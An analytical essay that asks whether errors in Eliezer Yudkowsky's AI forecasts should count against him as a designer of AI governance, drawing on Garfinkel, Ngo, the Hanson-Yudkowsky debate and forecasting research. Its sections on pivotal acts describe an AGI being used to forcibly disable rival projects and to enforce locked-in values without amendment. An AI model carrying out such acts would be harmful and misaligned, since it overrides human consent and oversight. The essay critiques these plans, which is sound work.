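# Whether errors in technical forecasting predict errors in designing an AI settlement

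## What is an AI settlement, and how are forecasting errors used against its designers?

An AI settlement is a lasting arrangement that determines who controls advanced AI, under what rules and for what ends. It could be a treaty among states, a world regulator with power over every large data centre, or a set of values that AI systems enforce on everyone. Its designers are the people who choose its terms, whether or not anyone else consents.

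For about two decades, a fairly small circle of researchers has thought about what the terms of an AI settlement should be. Most of them fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do) could escape human control and kill everyone. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer whose early worries led to the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some people in this circle also forecast how AI would arrive, and several of their boldest forecasts failed or now look far too confident. Critics infer that people who were wrong about the technology should not decide the institutions and values that everyone else will have to live under. A reader can accept some steps of that inference and reject others.

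### Revisable or locked in, agreed or imposed

Settlements differ in how easily people can change them later. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which nobody can in practice change an arrangement or its values any more. Settlements also differ in how many of the people they bind agreed to them. An imposed settlement takes effect without the consent of most of those people.

At one extreme, a settlement is agreed and revisable. For example, twenty governments might sign a treaty that caps the computing power any company may use to train a model, lapses after five years, and lets any member leave on a year's notice. At the other extreme, a settlement is imposed and locked in. A single company might use its AI to disable every rival data centre, write a charter for the world, and hand enforcement to AI systems that accept no amendments, even from the company's own board. A settlement can also be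 agreed but locked in, if a world referendum ratifies that same charter, or imposed but revisable, if the winners of a war impose a licensing regime that expires unless national parliaments renew it.

No human institution has achieved real permanence so far, but *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve and pursue a set of values for millions of years.

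Much of the worry about imposed settlements concerns the pivotal act, a decisive action, usually by one AI project, that aims to end the danger from all other projects. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, describes the version he most dislikes, in which a team with a safe AGI forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. The team might wipe competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, generate media campaigns against them, or threaten them. A pivotal act imposes something on everyone, but it need not lock anything in. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, expects that a few people will have to carry one out and wants them to leave the long-term questions to a wider process afterwards.

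Nothing in force in December 2026 is a settlement in the full sense. In September, President Trump and executives of six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The firms have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the US Treasury secretary announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from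 the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The argument, step by step

The case against the designers runs like this:

1. The designers made confident technical forecasts about AI, and the forecasts were wrong.
2. Those errors show something about the designers' judgment, or about the premises they reason from.
3. Designing a settlement calls on the same judgment or the same premises.
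4. Nobody can repair an error in a settlement once it has locked in.
5. So the designers should not settle matters alone.

Much of the material for step 1 comes from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), which lists forecasts by Yudkowsky, from nanotechnology to the suddenness of AI progress, and finds in them "some tendency toward expressing dramatic views with excessive confidence". The essay is about how far to trust his risk estimates. It does not discuss who should write the rules for a world with AGI, so anyone who applies it to that question has to supply steps 3 and 4 separately.

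Garfinkel also takes AI risk seriously (he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage), but we can infer very little about him from Yudkowsky's forecasting errors. If "the designers" means everyone who worries about AI, step 1 needs a much broader record than Yudkowsky's.

Unlike the earlier steps, step 4 makes an error more serious without making one more likely. It applies equally to a permanent settlement designed by people who have never made a bad forecast. On its own, it is therefore a reason to avoid lock-in. It is a reason to keep particular people away from the drafting only if steps 2 and 3 also hold.

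### What a failed forecast is evidence of

A forecaster can be wrong without being at fault. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives each of a hundred claims a 90% chance is well calibrated if about ninety come true. If only sixty do, the forecaster is overconfident, meaning the stated probabilities are more extreme than their accuracy supports.

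A single miss at 90% shows little, because one such forecast in ten should fail. Three misses out of three show much more, since that would happen only one time in a thousand if the forecasts were independent and the forecaster well calibrated. But if a critic picked the three misses from a hundred forecasts made at 90%, they show nothing, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss about ten. Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and grants that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. In his later reflections on the essay, he also concedes that he gave too little support for its central claim about deference, though he still thinks the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

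How much a missed forecast should count also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to go wrong. The forecast alone does not determine which class is right. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably end in human extinction. One commenter put this in the class of bad high-school essays, which nearly everyone has written and which predict nothing about the adult. Garfinkel rejects the comparison, arguing that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation and devote years to stopping it. He puts the forecast in a class with Yudkowsky's present near-certainty of doom from AI, which makes the miss count for much more.

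### Error through the judge and error through the premises

Step 2 contains an "or", and the two halves lead to quite different complaints.

Error through the judge is a wrong forecast that matters because it reveals a fault of judgment, such as overconfidence, that is likely to recur in other work. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is an example. Nobody drafting an AI settlement today needs a date for nanotechnology, so the mistake could bear on the draft only as a sign of a habit, if at all. Evidence that the habit has gone would then count in the designer's favour. Yudkowsky has disavowed all his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel finds that Yudkowsky's published account of his early mistakes is mostly about why he was slow to see the danger of misaligned AI, and hardly covers the overconfident forecasts.

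An error through the premises occurs when a settlement rests on a false technical belief. One such belief may be that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, will be sudden rather than gradual. According to Garfinkel, the early arguments for AI risk used a very sudden takeoff as a central premise, and many people in the field have since moved away from it. If takeoff is sudden, one project may get far ahead of all the others with no time to consult anybody, and a plan for a pivotal act at least makes sense. If takeoff is gradual, the same plan pits one project against rivals with similar tools, during years in which governments could have negotiated. This kind of error doesn't depend on the designer's character, because even a very well-calibrated person who took the premise on trust from a colleague would draw up the same bad plan.

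In a discussion beneath Soares's essay, Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit it, expected a short interval between the first AI that matches top human scientists and the point when humans can no longer keep up. He reasoned from the board game Go, where programs went from being unable to beat a professional to being unbeatable by any professional in less than a year. He thought the interval for science might be one year or perhaps five, while most hopes for governance seemed to him to need something like fifty. A critic replied with examples from arms control. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, and the New START treaty took about two years. By the critic's figures, states could agree a treaty within five years but not within one, so the choice between an agreed and an imposed settlement depends on a technical forecast that nobody can yet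 check.

False premises and poor judgment also call for different remedies. An outsider can find a false premise in a draft, correct it and rework the clauses that depend on it. Poor judgment is harder to locate because it may have affected every clause a little, so the natural protection is to discount the designer's confidence or give other people a veto.

### The reply that these are separate subjects

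Defenders of the designers can attack step 3 by arguing that predicting AGI's date and architecture is a different subject from designing institutions and choosing values. Predicting when AGI will arrive, and in what form, means guessing at chip prices, investment and algorithms that nobody has invented. To design a good institution, people need to know how the powerful get round limits, what the governed will put up with and how rules can change without collapsing, and history offers plenty of evidence on all of that. Nor, on this view, is a wrong date for AGI evidence about whether cruelty is bad. Even Garfinkel says only that people should want to know a thinker's track record "at least within the relevant domain".

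This is a good reply to the claim that ignorance of one subject implies ignorance of another. It is weaker when the fault is overconfidence, since someone overconfident about one subject could plausibly be overconfident about others. It also doesn't address design errors caused by false premises, because a designer with excellent political sense but a false belief about takeoff will still design for conditions that differ from the real ones.

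Some defenders also rely on a connection between technical competence and good judgment about power. Soares is hopeful partly because any group that solves alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) well enough to end the danger will have to be exceptionally competent and sane, which he associates with a willingness not to abuse the power. If he is right, technical success is evidence of good judgment about power, and it is hard to maintain that technical failure is no evidence of poor judgment.

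### Three conclusions of different strength

"The designers should not settle matters alone" is vague, and people who agree with it may mean any of these:

- Give the designers' views no extra weight.
- Expect their design to be worse than other people's.
- Never let them impose it.

Garfinkel argues for a version of the mildest claim. Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk, he says, deserve no more deference than those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that one should correct for the overconfidence and then go on listening, because original thinkers are rare and coherent worldviews are worth more than well-tuned numbers. He gave a worked case. Suppose the value of a research organisation depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo thinks 10% likely. Halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give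 it 30% of the weight, and give the rest to Ngo's:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The organisation looks about twice as valuable as it does on Ngo's figure alone, and Ngo considers a factor of two small in decisions as uncertain as these. Another commenter replied that the factor is often enormous. Someone who puts the probability of doom from AI at 99.99% should think that work to prevent extinction by pandemic matters in one world out of ten thousand, while someone who puts it at 50% should discount that work only by half.

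The choice to impose a settlement looks more like the pandemic case. A designer who believes that catastrophe is 99% likely if nobody acts would see a plan with a 90% chance of catastrophe as an improvement. If the true risk without action is 20%, the plan makes catastrophe four and a half times as likely. Ngo's advice to correct the numbers before using them is sound here, but it helps only if someone other than the designer corrects them.

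Before concluding that someone with a record of forecasting errors would design a worse settlement, we need to know who else would design it and how they have done on equally difficult questions. One side's errors alone can't show that the other side would do better. Ngo argues persuasively that for pioneers "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people without one have mostly avoided making large claims. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, was more accurate than Yudkowsky about the importance of computing power and data, but he also praised CYC, an AI project that, as Garfinkel notes, now looks like a dead end.

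A record of forecasting errors gives the least support to the claim that designers should never be allowed to impose a settlement. If a designer forecast well for the next ten years, they would earn back some trust, and "never" would have to become "not yet". People who mean "never" usually have another reason. Critch objects to pivotal acts because a company that plans one frightens its rivals and pushes them to race, and because an AGI that invades other people's property is dangerous in itself. He accepts that humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build that ability. These objections don't depend on failed forecasts, so they would apply even to a company run by the best forecasters in the world.

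## Which technical forecasts failed, and which of them would matter to a settlement?

The forecasts that critics hold against Yudkowsky run from 1999 to the mid-2010s, and they went wrong in different ways. Some named a year that has now passed. Others concerned the kind of program AGI would be, the computing power it would need, the speed of takeoff, or the number of projects that would matter. In a few cases the fault was too much confidence in an argument. An error about computing power could make a settlement fail even if an error about the year would not.

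### Two dates that passed

In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He also thought that its deliberate misuse was virtually certain, and that civilisation would end up in one of two stable states, superintelligence or extinction. If he was right, someone had to build superintelligence before nanotechnology was misused. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, this was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first meant to build AGI itself. An error about a date often does little harm to a design, but this date set the deadline for building AGI, and without it there was much less reason to hurry.

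In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's "final stage AI" to exceed human abilities between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The date was a fairly mild miss, since he called it only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. His claim about resources looks worse. In 2005 he still thought that a deeper version of his theory of intelligence might let a project succeed with very few people, provided they were brilliant.

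The team's early designs did no better. In 2001 the institute was developing a programming language called Flare, whose documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on the main design document of those years, and he suspects that it has not held up, partly because its author does not seem to have had machine learning in mind. He says, though, that he only skimmed that document and had not properly read a later paper on the same theme. The lack of successors is decent evidence that the designs were a dead end, but weaker evidence about how good Yudkowsky's reasoning was when he wrote them.

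### The brain in the basement

Late in 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts with the transcript of a live debate from June 2011. The best-known phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", comes from the live debate, although Garfinkel quotes it as part of the 2008 exchange. Yudkowsky had borrowed it to describe a programming team that finds a few deep insights, retreats to its basement and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The motion of the live debate, which is close to asking who would have to sign a settlement, was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

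The basement contains four separate claims, and they have fared differently.

On architecture, Yudkowsky claimed that intelligence depends mostly on deep insights into how a mind should work. In 2011 he guessed that about ten more such insights were needed, and probably not a hundred. Hanson thought that minds are powerful mainly because of their content, meaning the particular things they know and can do. He compared a mind to New York. A rival city built in the desert with better streets and subways would attract few residents, because a city's value comes from the many people already there doing specific things.

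Garfinkel notes that the huge amounts of data and computing power behind later progress favour Hanson, but Hanson's favourite example of content was CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In December 2008 he praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and said that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as CYC's founder believed, he would expect serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky replied that he would not fear CYC in its current form even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. He thought intelligence was about being able to learn many things, which a database of sentences could not do. He was right about CYC and saw that a machine would have to learn its content, but he badly underestimated how much data and computing power that would take. Hanson was right that content matters but wrong about where it would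 come from.

Yudkowsky's clearest miss was his second claim, that AGI would need only modest computing resources. He argued for it partly from biology: a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look very complicated beside a computer operating system, and a small change in design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel grants for the sake of argument that a program of ten million lines or fewer could do whatever a person can do, but training it might still take enormous computing power. In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky said he was not very afraid of governments, because AGI was not a problem one could solve by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it. A settlement based on that belief would have provided for monitoring small groups of clever programmers and neglected the governments and companies able to pay for large data centres.

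The third claim is about speed, and critics can easily overstate what Yudkowsky forecast. Garfinkel says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but it was Hanson who had raised that figure. Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except for the very end of the process, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology, and further growth after that. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and thinks the forecast remains extreme even at ten orders of magnitude with a delay, which seems fair. Yudkowsky did write in 2008 that "fast" meant weeks or hours, but he added ten days later that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

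Nobody has yet observed a takeoff of the kind the two men were arguing about. Yudkowsky has since said he expects business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, so a decade of steady progress cannot refute that view. It can weaken his reasons, though, because a sudden jump from a handful of ideas is harder to believe in if progress comes from ever larger amounts of computing power.

Fourth, Yudkowsky thought the explosion would be local, meaning that one project would outrun all the others. Hanson attacked this claim more than any other. In 2008 he listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as unequal resources and a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors level, such as leaks of information and shared standards. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output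 feeds back into its own improvement. Hanson admitted that copying a human brain into a computer might produce a sudden leader, because an almost correct copy would be useless and a correct one could do everything the original could. (He thought this was the most likely way for human knowledge to get into machines, which is another forecast that has not matched how AI developed.) They largely agreed about what would decide the number of leading projects, but disagreed about whether an AI that rewrites itself crosses a similar threshold.

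### Arguments held too firmly

Two further items on Garfinkel's list are about confidence. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps, including their reliance on a sudden takeoff. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky also relied on coherence arguments, which use a theorem about rational choice to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. Critics replied that we can infer little or nothing from this about what a future AI will do, because a very wide range of behaviour can count as maximising something.

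These examples are weaker evidence of error than a missed date, because they count as errors only if the reader agrees with Garfinkel on the substance. In his later reflections, he says he would add caveats to the coherence example or drop it, after encountering a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant. He would now claim only that assigning a very high probability to a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, when its advocates had not yet answered several possible objections.

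He also explains there how he found his examples, which he had not done in the original essay. He had been reading old papers and mailing lists for another purpose, and got the impression that a dramatic belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He wrote down the cases that came to mind first. When he realised he could not show they were representative, he kept them and called them cherry-picked. Such examples can establish that Yudkowsky made several bold errors, but we can't use them to estimate how often he errs.

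The other caveat is Yudkowsky's youth, which mostly affects the 1999 and 2001 cases. In a satirical dialogue about a "certain teenaged futurist", he replied that almost nobody in his circle attached probability distributions to forecasts in 1999. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasts' format but a weaker defence of their content, since "virtual certainty" expresses a very high probability. Youth does not excuse the claims about computing power, which he was still making at thirty-one.

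### Hits, and forecasts with numbers attached

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky posted a list of failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hanson commented that scoring a forecaster properly requires the probability he gave to each item and someone else's forecasts of the same items for comparison. Most of Yudkowsky's own forecasts come with neither, so his defenders and critics alike have trouble scoring them.

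Yudkowsky's greatest success was taking advanced AI seriously when very few people did. Garfinkel names him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and spreading concern about its risks. But this was a judgment about which subject would matter, and someone can be right that the world needs rules for AGI while having mistaken beliefs about the technology those rules must govern.

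Yudkowsky forecast AI progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad better than Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects smoother progress. Both recorded a probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores within days of each other.

Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the result favours him by at least two to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one at those figures (0.92 divided by 0.84). Yudkowsky did better, though he too was prepared to think gold unlikely. The result is evidence about how quickly AI gains a particular skill, but very weak evidence about whether one project can pull far ahead of the others. Two companies reached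 the mark in the same few days, which is unexpected on the basement story.

*AI 2027*, a more recent forecast published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, gives dates and quantities that people can check. It describes the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month, with AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027. Early in 2026, members of the team graded the predictions for 2025. They found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the forecast pace, with a good deal of variation between measures, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own work, but they did publish a result that was somewhat unfavorable to them.

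If progress continued at 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer would stretch to about 35, moving the milestone from March 2027 to around March 2028. The extra year would give negotiators useful time, but it would not change who they are. In the scenario, one American company leads, a Chinese rival follows closely and both governments become deeply involved, and a uniform delay would change none of that. A designer who relied on the scenario would have a much bigger problem if ten companies in six countries turned out to be equally advanced.

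### What each error would change

The cases look like this when sorted by kind. "Date" covers the pace of progress before AGI, and "speed" means the speed of takeoff.

| Forecast | Kind | How it stands | What it bears on in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | Date, confidence | Failed | The deadline, and so the case for haste |
| Superhuman AI from a small team, around 2008 to 2010 | Date, resources | Failed | Who is able to build AGI |
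| Flare and the early AI designs | Architecture | No promising successor known | What inspectors should look for |
| AGI with little computing power | Resources | Looks wrong so far | Whether controls on chips can work |
| Takeoff in weeks or hours | Speed | Untested | Time to consult anyone |
| One project outruns the world | Number of projects | Untested, with weaker support | Who must be a party |
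| Early risk arguments and coherence arguments | Confidence | In dispute | How far to discount the designer's probabilities |
| CYC as a store of knowledge for AI (Hanson) | Architecture | Failed | What inspectors should look for |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Date | Yudkowsky closer than Christiano | The timetable |
| *AI 2027* | Date | About 65% of the forecast pace | The timetable |

The amount of computing power AGI requires determines how many people a settlement has to bind. If AGI needs enormous data centres, the necessary parties are the firms that make advanced chips, the companies that buy them in bulk and the states that host the data centres. That list is short, and inspectors can count the hardware. If a few brilliant people can build AGI on ordinary computers, the parties include every capable programmer on earth. No treaty could hold them without intrusive surveillance, and a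 designer might well conclude that one trustworthy group should build AGI first and impose its terms. Yudkowsky's error about resources therefore made an imposed settlement look more attractive. But a treaty that counts only chips would stop working if researchers later found out how to build AGI with a small fraction of today's computing power.

An error about takeoff speed changes whether there is time to put a settlement in place. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a takeoff lasting two years. Hanson observed that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. They disagreed about whether outsiders would see what was happening, which depends on the resources the project needs, since a very large data centre is much harder to hide than a basement.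 Governments with early warning of a two-year takeoff could at least attempt an agreement, but if the project stayed secret, they would be no better off than in a two-week takeoff.

Evidence about computing power makes a single runaway project less likely but does not rule one out. Even if a cheap computer in a basement is not enough, a company with the world's largest data centre could, in principle, build an AI that improves itself in a few months, before competitors could respond. Yudkowsky would then have been right about the danger of a fast, local takeoff despite being wrong about the hardware, and the settlement would need to bind that company before it started the project.

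### Original ideas and trustworthy probabilities

In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo developed a method from his advice to correct Yudkowsky's numbers and keep listening to him. He argued that coherent worldviews are rare, so a sensible person should keep each good one intact, work out which policies follow from it, and find a compromise between those policies. Each worldview would have the most influence on the issues that are most important within it. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of perhaps 15 or 20%.

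Ngo would prefer to judge thinkers by how well their past recommendations turned out, and he counts Yudkowsky's main one, to start technical alignment research early, as clearly good. On this approach exact probabilities matter less, because someone who puts the chance of nanotechnology within a decade at 50% and someone who puts it at 90% will probably both recommend work on nanotechnology safety. Ngo also worried that lists of failed forecasts reward people who say little. Thinkers who blend their own reasoning with everyone else's opinions will look better calibrated than those who report only their own, even if they have contributed no ideas.

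Garfinkel answered that people were confusing whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel did not dispute, with whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight. In his later reflections he added that being the first to take the laboratory-leak theory of covid seriously does not make someone the best judge of whether it is true. A person can even be early because they are overconfident and believe something before the evidence justifies it.

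Ngo shows that the misses are a poor reason to stop reading Yudkowsky, and his point about quiet people is a problem for anybody who compares track records. Garfinkel shows that having the idea first doesn't make a person's 99% estimate trustworthy. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the exchange, found a weakness in Ngo's preferred test. He rated past recommendations the best guide to a thinker's future value, at seven out of ten, but gave them one out of ten for how easy they are to assess. He rated coherence a poor guide because many coherent worldviews are wrong.

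Ngo's method is even harder to apply to a settlement. A funder can give a fifth of the budget to one worldview's projects and the rest to others, but nobody can divide a single charter that binds the whole world. Every worldview would also want to use its influence on that one decision, so none would trade it for influence over something it cared about less. His nanotechnology example has a similar limit. Safety research is a good idea whether the danger is 50% or 90% likely, but the plan that Yudkowsky's institute started with, to build AGI before nanotechnology could kill everyone, needed the danger to be both very probable and very near. The more drastic and permanent a plan is, the more the case for it depends on the probability itself, and Garfinkel has the stronger argument about such plans.

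## How far does good or bad judgment carry over from one field to another?

If we know only that a designer has forecast AI badly, we should expect the institutions they design to be somewhat worse than an average colleague's, unless skill at forecasting AI is unrelated to skill at designing institutions. How much worse depends on how much of the bad record was bad luck and how strongly the two skills are correlated. Psychologists have measured domain transfer, the carrying over of skill or error from one field to another, between several kinds of judgment, but not yet between these two.

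### A formula for transfer

Call the field with the known record A and the other field B. Then:

expected skill in B = score in A × correlation between the true skills × √(reliability of A)

Scores and skills here are in standard deviations from the average, so about two-thirds of people fall between −1 and +1. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in skill, and the rest comes from luck. The formula uses the square root of reliability because that is the correlation between a person's score and their skill. It multiplies this correlation in field A by the correlation between skill in A and skill in B, assuming that luck in A is unrelated to skill in B.

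Take a forecaster with a score of −1.5, which is worse than about 93% of their peers, on a test with a reliability of 0.5. The best estimate of their true forecasting skill is −1.5 × 0.71, or about −1.06. This is closer to average than the score, because people with very bad scores have usually been unlucky as well. The last step depends on the correlation between the two skills:

| Correlation between the true skills | Expected skill in B | Chance of being better than average in B |
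|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 46% |
| 0.4 | −0.42 | 33% |
| 0.7 | −0.74 | 20% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the last column also assumes that skills follow a bell curve. In the middle row, one in three people with this bad record would still be better than average at designing institutions. The record is a reason to prefer an otherwise equal candidate, but a careful reading of the candidates' drafts could easily outweigh it.

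We lack even the first number for Yudkowsky, because few of his forecasts can be compared with other people's forecasts of the same events. The formula also assumes that the person's skill has stayed the same. His nanotechnology forecast dates from 1999. If the correlation between a person's skill then and now were 0.5, every figure in the middle column would halve.

### When three misses are one mistake

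Critics can also reason directly from misses to a trait. Say the odds that a given forecaster is generally overconfident start at 1 to 3, or 25%. Say also that an overconfident forecaster is three times as likely as a well-calibrated one to make a certain kind of miss. That would fit someone who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time, because they miss 30% of such forecasts and a well-calibrated forecaster misses 10%. This ratio of three is the likelihood ratio, and each independent miss multiplies the odds by it. After three independent misses:

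1/3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, so the forecaster is overconfident with a probability of 90%. But suppose all three misses follow from one false belief. Once the first has happened, the other two were bound to happen whether or not the person is generally overconfident, so they add nothing:

1/3 × 3 = 1

The probability is about 50%. This figure is also illustrative, but a critic who counted the same mistake three times would be nearly certain instead.

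Yudkowsky's misses aren't all independent. His claims about small teams, modest computing power and a runaway leader follow fairly naturally from his belief in a few deep insights, but his nanotechnology forecast doesn't. If we count those three claims as one miss and nanotechnology as another, the odds come to 3 to 1, or 75%. On these assumptions, the true figure might be a little higher, since someone can believe in deep insights and still expect training to need huge amounts of computing power.

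Successful forecasts also count as evidence. In this example, when forecasters say they are 90% confident, the overconfident one is right 70% of the time and the well-calibrated one 90% of the time, so each hit multiplies the odds that a forecaster is overconfident by about 0.78. Between four and five hits cancel one miss. Nobody can do this calculation properly from a list made up mainly of misses, such as Garfinkel's.

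### Forecasting skill from one topic to another

The best evidence that some people are better forecasters than others comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won using forecasts from thousands of online volunteers. The tournament measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect forecast gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. Each year the project named the best 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams.

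Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* six years later, reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that performance in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with performance in the next across all the project's forecasters. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Luck alone could not produce that, though promotion also gave them better teammates, which may have helped. The project's researchers also grouped questions by region, format and how long they stayed open, and found that people who did well on one group tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for a large part of the differences between people.

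Other measures of how consistent forecasting skill is vary widely. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects results from many studies of forecasting skill. When researchers randomly split the questions answered by 515 Good Judgment forecasters in half, scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75. Correlations between people's end-of-season rankings were 0.37 and 0.44. In the project's prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, the correlations between rankings were 0.25 and 0.18.

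We can use the 0.75 figure to estimate how little a handful of forecasts reveals. Each half contained about 21 questions per person. By the standard formula for shortening a test, a score from five such questions would have a reliability of about 0.41, and a score from three about 0.29. Garfinkel's list is about that short, and its items are much less uniform than tournament questions.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also report a rare direct test of transfer between subjects, from Tetlock's earlier study of political experts' forecasts, collected between 1987 and 2003. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts inside their speciality with those outside it. The correlation was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Noise in the scores lowers these correlations, so the true skills must be more closely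 related. If every score had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected figures would be 0.78 and 0.62. With a reliability of 0.75, they would be 0.52 and 0.41.

That is substantial transfer, but both subjects were part of world politics, and in both the experts were putting probabilities on events. An expert on the Soviet Union who forecasts Canadian elections is still forecasting, whereas someone who goes from forecasting AI to drafting a charter changes the task as well as the subject.

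Knowing the subject helped surprisingly little. Tetlock's experts rated the relevance of their own expertise, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with their calibration. In later tournaments, scores on tests of political knowledge had correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 with accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the tournament's 38 near-term questions. These results suggest that much of accuracy comes from habits more general than knowledge of a field. That helps the critics' case, because a bad record in one field would mean little in the next if accuracy came mostly from such knowledge.

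### From forecasts to puzzles

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether good forecasters are also better at other kinds of judgment. They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 ordinary forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some of the forecasters took both.

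In one task, people imagined an intelligence report saying, for example, that China was "likely" to seize a disputed shoal. They gave the probability they thought the word stood for, and the lowest and highest it could plausibly mean. Superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges and put "almost certain" and "almost impossible" further apart, but they were no better at keeping a word's meaning constant from one event to another.

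Other tasks had right answers. In one, a doctor had to choose between two tests, and the less informative one was more likely to confirm the favoured diagnosis. In another, the doctor could order a scan whose result could not improve the choice of treatment. The second survey had five problems in which people had to revise a probability after new evidence. In one, they had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. One woman in a hundred in her group has the disease, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The right answer is 7.8%, though many people answer 80%. Healthy women so outnumber women with cancer that most positive results are false alarms.

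| Share who gave the right answer | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more informative test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declined the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best in every row, although their small lead over ordinary forecasters on the useless scan could be due to chance. But when Mellers and colleagues looked only at people who got the probability problems wrong, superforecasters' errors were smaller in just one of ten comparisons. A superforecaster who didn't know the rule for combining the numbers, or didn't apply it, was usually as far off as a student. The superforecasters' advantage looks more like a technique that some people have learned than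 generally more accurate judgment.

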